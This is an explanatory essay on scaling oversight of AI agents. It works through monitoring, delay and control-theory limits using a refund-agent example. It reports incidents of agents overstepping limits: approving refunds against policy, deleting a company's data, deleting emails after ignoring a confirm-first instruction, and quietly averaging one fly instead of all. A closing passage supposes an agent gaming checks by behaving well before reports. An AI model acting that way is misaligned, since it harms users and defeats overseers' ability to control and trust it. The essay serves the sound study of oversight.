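# How oversight should scale with an AI agent's reach, speed and volume of action

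## What are an agent's reach, speed and action volume, and what makes oversight strong?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, a language model turns the goal into a plan, and the software around the model carries the plan out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act on connected systems. An agent that misreads a refund policy can pay out money by mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give the customer a wrong answer.

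Oversight means checking what an agent does and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. Both people and automatic checks can do this. How much oversight an agent needs depends on how often it makes errors and how much harm those errors can do before someone intervenes.

One example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It reads the complaint, looks up the order, decides on an amount and sends the money. Such agents exist, and some go wrong. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, relays an account by IBM's Suja Viswesan of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

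### Reach, speed and action volume

Reach is how much one action can affect, counting the systems, people, money and data within the agent's permissions. For the refund agent, the obvious measure is the largest refund it may issue without asking. An agent with a $500 ceiling has more reach than one with a $50 ceiling, and permission to edit customer accounts would add to that reach. Model quality alone does not determine reach. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the "harness" (the software that manages its context, tools and credentials), the environment it acts on, and whoever delegates authority to it. They point out that a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one can have no authority to act. The shop could therefore raise its agent's reach tenfold on a settings page without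 changing the model.

Speed is how soon an action follows a decision, and how many actions an agent can take before an overseer can respond. If a supervisor takes 30 minutes to notice a bad refund and switch the agent off, an agent that issues ten refunds a minute will issue 300 in that time. This was seldom a problem with human staff, because their tools were slow. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that L'Oréal advisers once clicked through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code, and now type a prompt. The old screens were presumably not designed as a safeguard, but they limited a mistaken adviser to about six codes an hour.

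Action volume is the total number of actions over a period, summed over all copies of the agent. Twenty copies that each make ten refunds a minute make 200 a minute together, or 288,000 a day, although no single copy has become faster. Copies also tend to fail in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that deployments which share a model, data or infrastructure may also share weaknesses, so if one copy misreads the refund policy, the other nineteen are likely to misread it too. Reach, speed and action volume together make up an agent's leverage.

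### The four parts of oversight strength

Four measurable things determine how strong a check is: the share of actions it covers, its miss rate, the delay before a stop, and its power to stop or undo actions.

A firm can check every refund an agent issues, or only one in a thousand or fewer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recall that network security teams had more traffic than they could store, so they sampled it, for instance by logging one packet in every 1,000. The share checked can also vary with the depth of the check. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses automatic classifiers to look for policy violations in model outputs. It cut their computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and running the heavier analysis only on what that check flagged. A firm that says it checks everything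 may therefore mean only that everything gets a light check.

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through. A clerk who glances at each refund for two seconds covers 100% of them but may still approve most of the bad ones.

Delay is the time from an agent's first harmful action to the moment it halts, including the time taken to notice the problem and to respond. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone noticed.

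Two incidents in *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, the English and Welsh institute of chartered accountants, show what can happen when people lack the power to stop an agent or undo its actions. The founder of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, was monitoring a coding agent when it deleted the company's data in nine seconds, and he could do nothing about it. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told the open-source agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost this instruction from its working memory and began deleting her emails, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning, and it separates halting an agent from reversing what it has already done.

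A check can be strong in one of these parts and weak in another. The PocketOS founder had close to full coverage and almost no detection delay, but no power to intervene. An auditor who goes through last month's refunds line by line may miss very little and have full authority to shut the agent down, but will find problems several weeks late.

### Before, during and after an action

When a check acts has a large effect on which of the four parts it is good at.

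Approval comes before an action takes effect. For example, an agent proposes a $400 refund and waits, and if the refund is refused, the shop loses nothing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts confirmation prompts before high-impact actions among the requirements for irreversible actions. It proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the held action, so the refund agent could keep answering other customers while one large payment awaits approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed requests can lower the quality of review, and the Singapore Consensus holds that people cannot approve each action once agents' chains of action grow long. Users who see too many prompts start clicking through them with less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action, it is only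 notifying the user, who no longer has control over that action.

Monitoring takes place while the agent works. A person or a program watches the refunds go out and halts the agent when the amounts or the pattern look wrong, so the shop bears any loss up to that point. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and places the structural problem in the action phase, where supervision close enough to work would defeat the autonomy that people want from an agent. That objection applies most strongly to human monitors. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, recommends automated monitors in its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. These monitors flag anomalies and then either halt the agent or call a person, though the report acknowledges that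 they can cost about as much as the agents themselves.

Review takes place after the agent has acted, using its outputs and records. It allows time for thought, but it can only limit or repair harm, and the records can be hard to get through. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

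Developers also do a good deal of oversight work before a run begins. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who use software agents, lists advance limits and joint planning as oversight work alongside monitoring and review. An advance limit such as a ceiling of $50 per refund lowers the agent's reach even if nobody reviews the refunds, so it is better counted as a reduction in leverage than as a stronger check.

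Each of the three times gives a different view, so none makes the others redundant. Zhu and Cai write that a user who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong amount in one payment. An operator who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds.

### Exposure before a stop

The harm that a faulty agent does between its first harmful action and the moment it halts is its exposure before stop. A simple product estimates it:

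exposure before stop = actions per minute × share that are harmful × harm per harmful action × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop)

Suppose the refund agent issues ten refunds a minute and one in ten is harmful, so it issues one harmful refund a minute, each costing the shop $50. If the shop takes 25 minutes to notice and 5 more to shut the agent down, it loses 1 × $50 × 30 = $1,500. Now suppose the shop runs twenty copies of the agent and raises the refund limit, so each harmful refund costs $500.

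| Harmful refunds per minute | Cost of each | Time until the stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 30 minutes | $1,500 |
| 20 | $50 | 30 minutes | $30,000 |
| 1 | $500 | 30 minutes | $15,000 |
| 20 | $500 | 30 minutes | $300,000 |
| 20 | $500 | 9 seconds | $1,500 |

The agent's error rate and the supervisor's response time haven't changed, but the loss has grown 200-fold because volume rose twentyfold and reach rose tenfold, and the two increases multiply. To keep the loss at $1,500, the shop must stop the agent within nine seconds. The agent can issue three bad refunds in that time, and a person has very little time to think.

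Delay is the only part of oversight strength that the formula names, but the share checked and the miss rate affect its other terms. Approval reduces the number of harmful actions that take effect, and sampling affects how long detection takes. If the shop inspects one refund in 100 as it goes out and its inspectors miss a fifth of the bad ones, each harmful refund has a 0.8% chance of being caught, and the first one caught is, on average, the 125th. That takes about two hours at one harmful refund a minute and about six minutes at twenty a minute. Inspecting a constant share therefore finds a fault sooner in a busier agent, but after the same number of bad refunds, if the inspectors can keep up with twenty times the work. The time needed to shut the agent down does not shrink as the agent gets busier.

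### Harm outside the formula

The product assumes that loss accrues evenly and that stopping the agent prevents further loss, but some actions do all their damage at once. Once the PocketOS agent had deleted the data, a faster stop could not have saved anything. Only a check beforehand or a narrower permission would have helped. Partnership on AI classifies financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and these cover much of what companies want agents to do. Because of this irreversibility, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the traditional tools, emergency kill switches and rollbacks, may not always work. Harm can also compound, as when later decisions build on an early error, and then doubling the delay more than doubles the harm.

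A fault that nobody detects is a harder case, because the minutes to detect it have no upper limit. Passi and Singh observed a fault that almost went undetected in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers had asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off by averaging over all the flies. The agent used a single fly instead. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance, and the agent would have passed if the team had not gone back over its steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) claims more generally that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. Refunds are prone to undetected faults because customers who receive slightly too much have little reason to complain.

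The formula also gives an average, which doesn't show whether the copies share a fault. Say each of the twenty copies has a 1% chance on any day of a fault that costs $15,000. The expected loss is $3,000 a day whether the copies fail separately or together, because expected losses add up regardless of how the faults are related, as Sienicki and Sienicki prove in general form. If the copies fail separately, all twenty will almost never fail on the same day, but if they share one fault, they will all fail together about once in 100 days, at a cost of $300,000.

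Even where the formula holds, a nine-second stop is only one way to limit the loss to $1,500. The shop could keep its 30-minute delay if an approval step caught 199 of every 200 harmful refunds. It could also catch nine in ten and stop the agent within 90 seconds. Or it could combine the 90-second stop, which cuts the loss by a factor of 20, with the old $50 ceiling, which cuts it only tenfold and makes the agent less useful. Any set of improvements that multiplies to 200 gives the same result in the formula, but in practice a check may be easy to speed up and hard to make more accurate, or accurate only when it has little to read. Which part of oversight must grow as an agent's leverage grows, and in what proportion?

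## Why can a check that works on a slow agent fail on a fast one?

The exposure formula describes a check that halts a faulty agent once. Many checks instead adjust an agent repeatedly while it works. With these, a correction based on old information can make an error larger, a failure the formula doesn't cover. Control theory, the branch of engineering about keeping a system close to a target, gives exact conditions for this failure.

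### Feedback with a delay

Feedback means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and using the difference to decide what to do next. Michiels illustrates this in *Delays effects in dynamical systems and networks* with a person adjusting a shower. Water takes time to travel from the taps to the shower head, so someone who keeps turning the hot tap until the water feels right will have turned it too far.

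Suppose the refund agent also gives customers goodwill credits, and the shop has a budget for them that builds up evenly over the day. The error is the total credits given so far minus the budget built up so far. A supervisor reads a report that is one hour old and lowers the average credit by $5 for every $1,000 over budget, or raises it by $5 for every $1,000 under. The agent handles 100 complaints an hour, so a $5 cut recovers $500 an hour, half the reported error.

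Write x for the error, k for the rate of correction (here 0.5 per hour) and T for the age of the information (here 1 hour). The error then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −k × x(t − T)

where x(t − T) is the error as it stood T hours ago. The product kT is the loop gain, the size of the correction relative to the error it responds to over one trip around the loop. Here it is 0.5. If the credits have stood $1,000 over budget for an hour when the supervisor starts, the overspend falls to $500 after one hour and $125 after two. It then overshoots to about $40 under budget and settles.

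Suppose a new version of the agent handles 400 complaints an hour. The supervisor applies the same rule to the same report, but a $5 cut now recovers $2,000 an hour, so k is 2 and kT is 2. The overspend is gone after 30 minutes. The report doesn't show this for another hour, and by then the supervisor has pushed the credits $1,500 under budget. The credits then swing to $2,080 over budget, and after that to $2,870 under.

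| Complaints per hour | Age of report | Cut per $1,000 over | kT | What happens to a $1,000 overspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | $5 | 0.5 | $40 under after 3¾ hours, then settles |
| 400 | 1 hour | $5 | 2 | Swings grow by about 38% each time |
| 100 | 1 hour | $20 | 2 | The same growing swings |
| 400 | 15 minutes | $5 | 0.5 | $40 under after 56 minutes, then settles |
| 400 | 1 hour | $1.25 | 0.5 | $40 under after 3¾ hours, then settles |

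### Where the limit lies

Between swings that shrink and swings that grow lies a swing that repeats at a constant size. To find it, let x = cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing in radians per hour and a full cycle is 2π radians. The left side of the equation becomes −ω sin(ωt), and the right side becomes −k cos(ωt − ωT). A cosine that runs a quarter of a cycle late is a sine, so the two sides match when ωT = π/2 and ω = k. Together these give

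kT = π/2 ≈ 1.57

Corrections shrink the error below this limit and amplify it above. At the limit, the information about the error is a quarter of a cycle old, so the correction is strongest just as the error passes through zero, and it creates a new error in the opposite direction.

Michiels derives the same limit and adds that increasing the delay beyond it never makes this loop stable again. In *Control Theory Tutorial*, Frank (2018) plots three cases with k = 5. With no delay, the system moves smoothly to its target. With a delay of 0.25 (kT = 1.25), it swings before settling. With a delay of 0.33 (kT = 1.65), the swings grow.

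The exact threshold depends on how the information arrives. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) also covers a loop that takes a fresh reading once per period and acts on it until the next, and puts the limit for that loop at 2 instead of 1.57. A supervisor who gets an up-to-date report at the start of every hour therefore has slightly more room than one whose report is always an hour old.

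### Gain margin and phase margin

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. For the slow agent it is 1.57 / 0.5 = 3.14, so the shop could let the agent handle three times as many complaints under the old rule, but not four times as many.

The phase margin is the additional lag that the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. A correction that lags by half a cycle, or 180°, has the wrong sign, so it pushes the error up when the error is already high. Engineers measure the lag at the frequency at which the correction is as large as the swing that caused it. In the slow agent's loop, this is ω = k = 0.5, a cycle of 12.6 hours. Total credits lag a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, behind changes in the average credit, because a total takes time to build up. The hour's delay adds 29°, bringing the lag to 119°. This leaves a phase margin of about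 61°, equivalent to another 2.1 hours of delay.

Designers leave safety margins in a control loop in case it behaves differently than they expected. *Process Control*, a textbook, recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°. Mirkin's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* gives rules of thumb: a gain margin of about 2 to 4 (6 to 12 decibels) and a phase margin of 45° to 60°. The slow agent's loop meets both standards, so an engineer who reviewed it before the upgrade would have had no reason to object.

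A fast loop can have a large phase margin in degrees and still tolerate very little delay. Mirkin compares two loops that both have a phase margin of 135°, one of them 100 times faster than the other. The slow loop can tolerate 23.6 seconds of extra delay and the fast one only 0.24 seconds. This tolerable delay, called the delay margin, is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the engineer measures it. Raising the gain usually shortens the delay margin because it speeds up the loop and reduces the phase margin. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a set of online course notes, a tenfold rise in gain makes the loop ten times faster and lowers the phase margin from 100° to 85°, which cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.296 seconds.

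Mirkin warns against taking the margins too seriously, since a loop can have infinite gain and phase margins and still be close to instability. Each margin describes a change in one quantity while the other stays the same, but upgrading an agent can change both. If the slow agent's workload doubles and the extra records make the report 1.6 hours old, kT rises to 1.6 and the loop becomes unstable, although either change alone would have left it stable.

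### Why a stronger check has to be a quicker one

A supervisor who sees the swings growing may well decide to correct harder, which can destabilise even the slow agent. The table shows that raising the slow agent's cut from $5 to $20 per $1,000 gives kT = 2, and the swings then grow exactly as they do with the fast agent. Frank makes the general point that the higher a system's gain, the shorter the lag needed to destabilise it.

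Without changing the rule, the shop can restore the old margins for the fast agent only by cutting the age of the report from an hour to 15 minutes. Alternatively, it could make the corrections a quarter as strong. That would restore stability, but an overspend would take as long to clear as it did before the upgrade, while a faulty agent could build one up four times as fast. The supervisor can't overcome the delay by choosing a better k either. Michiels shows that the error in this loop cannot shrink at a lasting rate faster than 1/T, or a factor of about 2.7 per delay. In the long run, the supervisor can therefore remove at most 63% of the error per hour with an hour-old report, and at most 98% with a 15-minute-old one.

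Quicker checks also cost money, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this cost can undermine the autonomy that makes an agent worth using.

Prediction can prevent the swings. The supervisor knows which cuts took effect during the past hour, even though the report doesn't show their results yet, and can subtract their expected effect before ordering more. Michiels shows that with an exact model of the system, this removes the delay from the stability condition. The person in the shower does something similar by turning the tap a little and waiting. However, the supervisor has to know how the agent will respond to an instruction. Predictions based on past instructions also can't reveal a new fault, so the supervisor still learns of it an hour late.

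Adding a second check can make matters worse if neither check is adjusted for the other. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* includes a stable loop with a gain of 1.8 that takes one reading per period. Adding an immediate correction for part of each period makes the loop unstable, and the error grows by about 34% per period. The immediate correction removes much of the error, but the delayed one continues as if the error were unchanged. In the shop, an automatic filter might recover most of a $1,000 overspend within minutes, while the supervisor spends the next hour cutting credits because the report still shows $1,000.

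### Errors that grow by themselves

The overspend stays where it is if nobody touches it, but some errors spread. Suppose one copy of the agent writes a wrong refund rule into notes that all the copies share. Other copies read the rule, apply it and repeat it in notes of their own. If the error grows at rate a without any correction, the equation becomes

dx/dt = a × x(t) − k × x(t − T)

Corrections must now outpace the growth, so k has to be larger than a, but kT must still stay below an upper limit. At that limit, the swing again keeps a constant size. If θ is the angle the swing covers during the delay, matching the two sides of the equation gives tan θ / θ = 1/(aT). For angles between zero and a quarter of a cycle, the tangent is always larger than the angle, so the left side is above 1. A solution therefore exists only if aT is below 1, and the usable range of kT narrows as aT approaches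 1.

| aT | Values of kT that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.05 |
| 1 or more | None |

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) states that once the delay reaches 1/a, correction in proportion to the last known error fails at every gain. If the spread of the wrong refund rule doubles every hour, the growth rate a is 0.69 per hour and the information must be less than 87 minutes old. If the agents run four times as fast and the spread doubles every 15 minutes, the limit falls to 22 minutes. No gain would then work for a shop that reads its report after an hour, whereas with the credit budget it could have corrected more gently.

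More elaborate controllers can use the history of the error as well as its last known value. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that the delay these controllers can tolerate is also limited if they are linear and their rules stay constant over time. For a single error that grows steadily, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, give the limit as 2/a, so these controllers can at most double the tolerable delay, to 43 minutes for the faster agents. Middleton and Miller caution that their own controller for getting close to the limit may have poor margins and is not a practical design. They also point out that linear controllers whose rules vary over time can in theory tolerate any delay.

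The shop could also reduce *a* itself, though these results don't cover that option. If the copies cannot read one another's notes, a wrong rule in one copy won't spread to the others.

### A condition that needs no equations

All of these limits assume a known equation. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, assumes much less. It applies to two systems connected in a loop, each stable on its own. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify any signal. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, the loop is stable. The length of the delay doesn't matter, because delaying a signal doesn't make it larger.

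Suppose the supervisor monitors the average credit per customer instead of the running total, and that when the average jumps by $10, the supervisor's instruction and the agent's response together move the average back by at most $8. The next response is at most $6.40, the one after that at most $5.12, and the disturbance dies out. Nobody has to know how the agent works inside, only the most it can do in response to an instruction.

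This safety requires weak correction. If the $10 jump has a lasting cause, a supervisor whose correction equals 80% of the remaining error will end up with credits still $5.56 too high. A simple proportional rule with a gain below 1 always leaves more than half of a lasting error. The theorem also does not cover the credit budget or the spreading refund rule. The budget is a running total, so even a small steady excess makes it grow without limit, and the refund rule is unstable on its own.

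### When the controller changes its own rules

The supervisor in these examples follows one rule that never changes. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses a controller that is itself an AI agent and can change its rules as it runs. That agent steers a physical system, so its role is like the supervisor's, not the refund agent's. The results are therefore relevant to oversight mainly where the overseer is an adaptive monitor or another AI agent.

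Eslami and Yu define agency as the authority to change parts of the control system during operation, and distinguish it from autonomy. A controller with a fixed rule can run for years without help and still have no agency in this sense. They describe five levels of agency, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent can change while running | What this adds to the loop |
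|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Only the delay from sensing and computing |
| 2 | Its own settings and memory | Behaviour that drifts over time |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses | Sudden switches |
| 4 | How its components connect | Changes of structure |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | A moving target |

Engineers already know how to handle each of these effects separately. The paper's main result is about what happens when they occur together. In a stable system, errors die away at some rate when nothing else is changing, and Eslami and Yu treat this rate as a "stability budget". Adaptation, delay, switching and redesign each use up part of the budget, and the system is stable if some is left over.

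In the paper's simulated system, two strategies are each stable on their own, but switching between them too often can make the system unstable. Errors decay at a rate of 0.609 per second, while each switch can multiply the measured error by up to 2.2. The system must therefore stay with one strategy for at least ln 2.2 / 0.609 = 1.30 seconds for the decay to cancel that jump. Delay slows the decay and so lengthens the wait. With the paper's constants, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the minimum time between switches to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.25 seconds uses up the whole budget before the agent has switched or adapted.

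The simulation roughly agrees with the prediction. Eslami and Yu report that instability set in at about 1.2 seconds between switches, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 1.35. The 1.2 figure is consistent with a conservative condition, but 1.35 would mean that the system became unstable in a range that should be safe under the theory. The constants are estimates, so an error of that size is possible.

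They then ran two cases with all three effects present.

| | Budget | Used by adaptation | Used by delay | Used by switching | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable run | 0.609 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Unstable run | 0.609 | 2.800 | 0.500 | 1.971 | −4.662 |

The budget was negative from the start of the unstable run, before the error had visibly grown, and Eslami and Yu conclude that the budget's sign is a reliable early warning. Two runs are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the unstable run, adaptation alone used more than four times the budget, so the test provides little evidence about cases near the boundary.

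The idea of a shared budget seems more useful than the particular numbers. A monitor that retunes its thresholds every minute and also waits on a slow data feed can tolerate less retuning and less delay than separate tests of each would suggest. Eslami and Yu add that when different agents control the adaptation, the delay and the switching, none of them can verify the condition alone, so they need either a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates them jointly.

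### Checks that adapt to the agent's speed

A fixed control fails in the credit example because the loop gain rises with the agent's workload while the supervisor's rule stays the same. Gain scheduling, which Mazouchi includes among the basic tools of the field in *Ten Ideas Every Control Engineer Needs*, addresses this problem. The designer works out settings for several operating conditions in advance, and the controller measures the current condition and uses the matching setting. An autopilot, for instance, moves an aircraft's control surfaces less at high speed, because the same movement turns the aircraft more sharply at that speed.

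For the goodwill credits, the schedule could hold kT at 0.5. At 100 complaints an hour, the supervisor uses an hour-old report and a $5 cut. At 200, either the report must be no more than 30 minutes old or the cut must fall to $2.50, and at 400 the figures are 15 minutes or $1.25. To do this, the shop needs an accurate count of complaints across all copies of the agent. The schedule should also change more slowly than the loop it adjusts, or its changes will disturb the loop.

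Hysteresis keeps a check from switching on and off repeatedly by setting one threshold for tightening it and a lower one for loosening it. The shop might require approval for every credit once the overspend passes $1,000, and lift the requirement only when the overspend falls below $200. With a single threshold at $1,000, small changes in the overspend would turn the requirement on and off all day. A circuit breaker that restarts an agent automatically has the same problem. Eslami and Yu note that always picking the strategy that looks best at the moment can destabilise a system in this way, even though each choice is sensible on its own.

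They also prove that hysteresis guarantees a minimum time between switches, equal to the gap between the thresholds divided by the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can change. If the overspend can move by at most $400 an hour, an $800 gap guarantees two hours between switches. If the agent becomes four times as fast, so that the overspend can move by $1,600 an hour, the same gap guarantees only 30 minutes. To get the two hours back, the shop must widen the gap to $3,200 and tolerate larger errors before the check reacts. A hysteresis rule with fixed thresholds therefore also weakens as the agent speeds up.

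### How far the comparison holds

Nobody has equations for a language-model agent like those engineers have for a motor or a chemical reactor. The same instruction may change the agent's behaviour a lot on one day and hardly at all on another. Eslami and Yu concede that the constants in their theorem may be hard to establish for systems that use large language models, and their analysis doesn't cover misread instructions. A shop can still measure some of what it needs. Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to record detection, the quality of interventions, how long they take, the operator's workload and the outcome of recovery. Repeating such evaluations would give the shop a rough T and a range for k, and it could then use the worst values in that range.

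The formulas also differ in what a bad result means. The limit of 1.57 is exact for its simple loop, so a value above it means the swings will grow. The small-gain theorem and the stability budget give only sufficient conditions. A system that meets them is stable if the assumptions hold, but one that fails them may also be stable. A regulator who banned every agent with a negative budget would ban some safe ones. In practice, the swings do not grow forever, because the average credit cannot fall below zero. The loop instead alternates between no credits and very generous ones, which is still a failure.

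Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the analogy. A stable loop eventually brings the error back to zero, which is good enough for a budget, where smaller credits in the afternoon can make up for larger ones in the morning. But even a loop with excellent margins can't respond until at least one delay has passed, so stability is the wrong standard for actions that nobody can undo, such as the PocketOS deletion.

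Control theory also usually assumes that the system does not anticipate or game the controller's checks. A shower, for example, runs the same way whether or not someone is about to check the temperature. An agent that can read its instructions and infer when a check will happen might behave well just before each report, or meet the credit target by issuing larger refunds. In the second case, the supervisor would see a stable loop with zero error while the losses moved to an account that the report doesn't include. Shortening the delay would not reveal those losses, because the problem is which quantities the supervisor can see.

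## How much must an overseer see and be able to change?

A supervisor who gets every report on time can still fail if the reports leave out the fault, or if none of the available corrections would fix it. The law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s, covers both problems. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations.

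### The law of requisite variety

Variety is the number of different possibilities in a set. Under Ashby's law, a regulator needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes control as the opposite of sending a message, because a good regulator keeps the variety of disturbances from reaching what it protects.

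Ashby's proof uses a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. Suppose the refund agent can go wrong in six ways, the supervisor has two remedies, and no remedy gives the same outcome for two different faults. The right outcome, a customer with the correct sum, then appears at most once in each column, so the supervisor can put right at most two of the six faults. Every other outcome can also occur at most twice, so the six faults lead to at least 6 / 2 = 3 different outcomes. In bits (the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities), the division becomes a subtraction:

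variety of outcomes ≥ variety of faults − variety of responses

Ashby also covered the case where one remedy works for several faults. If each remedy fixes three of the six faults, two remedies are enough. Switching the agent off works for every fault, including those nobody has thought of, provided the shop can accept a stopped agent. But it doesn't recover money the agent has overpaid to customers, so repairing the damage still requires a variety of responses.

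The supervisor also needs enough information to choose between responses. A supervisor with six remedies and a dashboard that shows only a red or a green light can match at most two remedies to the situation, so adding a seventh would not help. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. The PocketOS founder had the opposite problem, because he could see the deletion but had no way to respond.

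### Does a good overseer need a model of the agent?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that regulating a system successfully requires a model of it. In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

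In any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could shift towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. That would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Since the responses it uses in each state all lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

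Conant and Ashby's proof supports a weaker claim than their title states. They note that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem covers only some good regulators. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a regulator that only copies its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success for the shop, because an agent that underpays every customer by exactly $10 makes errors with zero entropy.

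Later work gives narrower conditions under which a regulator does need a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, information arrives in two parts, and the regulator must store as little of the first part as possible. For example, a supervisor might read the agent's log in the morning, keep short notes, and learn only in the afternoon which of many possible problems needs solving. If the problems are varied enough, the shortest notes that always allow the best decision must contain the probability of each possible state of the agent, given the log. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points to the internal model principle of control theory as the rigorous result in this area. Under that principle's conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

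Virgo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that an observer can interpret any regulator that keeps a system within bounds as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. A $50 refund ceiling, for instance, keeps every refund within bounds without tracking anything about the agent.

Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes, and this distinction is more useful for oversight than their theorem. A cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, but the skin senses cold air and triggers a response before the blood has cooled. Regulation that waits for an error can never be perfect, because the error has to occur first. A supervisor who watches refund totals can react only after an error, while one who checks the rule the agent is about to apply can prevent it.

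### The data-rate theorem

Some errors grow by themselves, like the wrong refund rule that spreads through shared notes. For these errors, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which an overseer needs to receive information.

Suppose a supervisor knows only that an error lies somewhere in a range of width W. In one step the error multiplies by a, so the range widens to aW. A report of R bits can pick out one of 2^R parts of that range, and if the parts are equal, the remaining uncertainty is aW / 2^R. The supervisor's correction moves the range towards zero but doesn't narrow it. Uncertainty therefore shrinks only if a / 2^R is below 1, or

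R > log2 a

A cleverer correction can't overcome this limit. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that when random disturbances also arrive at every step, the number of different messages needed is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one. For example, *a* = 1.5 requires two messages and *a* = 2.5 requires three.

*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, gives an example that can be restated in dollars. The gap between refunds and their target grows by half each hour, and new mistakes shift refunds by up to $500 in either direction. Once an hour, the supervisor learns only whether refunds are above or below the target, and corrects them by $1,500 in the opposite direction. If refunds start within $2,000 of the target, they stay within $2,000 of it.

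The theorem requires more than one bit for each doubling of the error. If the effect of a wrong refund rule doubles every hour, the supervisor needs more than one bit an hour, or more than four if the agents run four times as fast. People can read far more than that, so the limit rarely matters for a single quantity. But the bits needed for independent errors add up. A thousand unrelated errors that each double hourly need more than 1,000 bits an hour, whereas one error shared by a thousand copies of an agent still needs a little over one.

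When reviews are less frequent, each one must carry more information. Over n steps, uncertainty grows by a factor of a^n, so a review every n steps needs more than n × log2 a bits, which is n times the minimum for a review at every step. The table shows this for the error that grows by half each hour.

| Time between reviews | Growth in uncertainty | Minimum bits per review | Error that new mistakes can build up before the next review |
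|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5-fold | 0.58 | $500 |
| 8 hours | 26-fold | 4.7 | About $25,000 |
| 24 hours | 16,834-fold | 14.0 | About $17 million |

The last column assumes that the previous review removed the error completely, so more detailed reviews would not lower its figures. A daily review with enough bits keeps the error from growing forever, but the error can still become very large between reviews.

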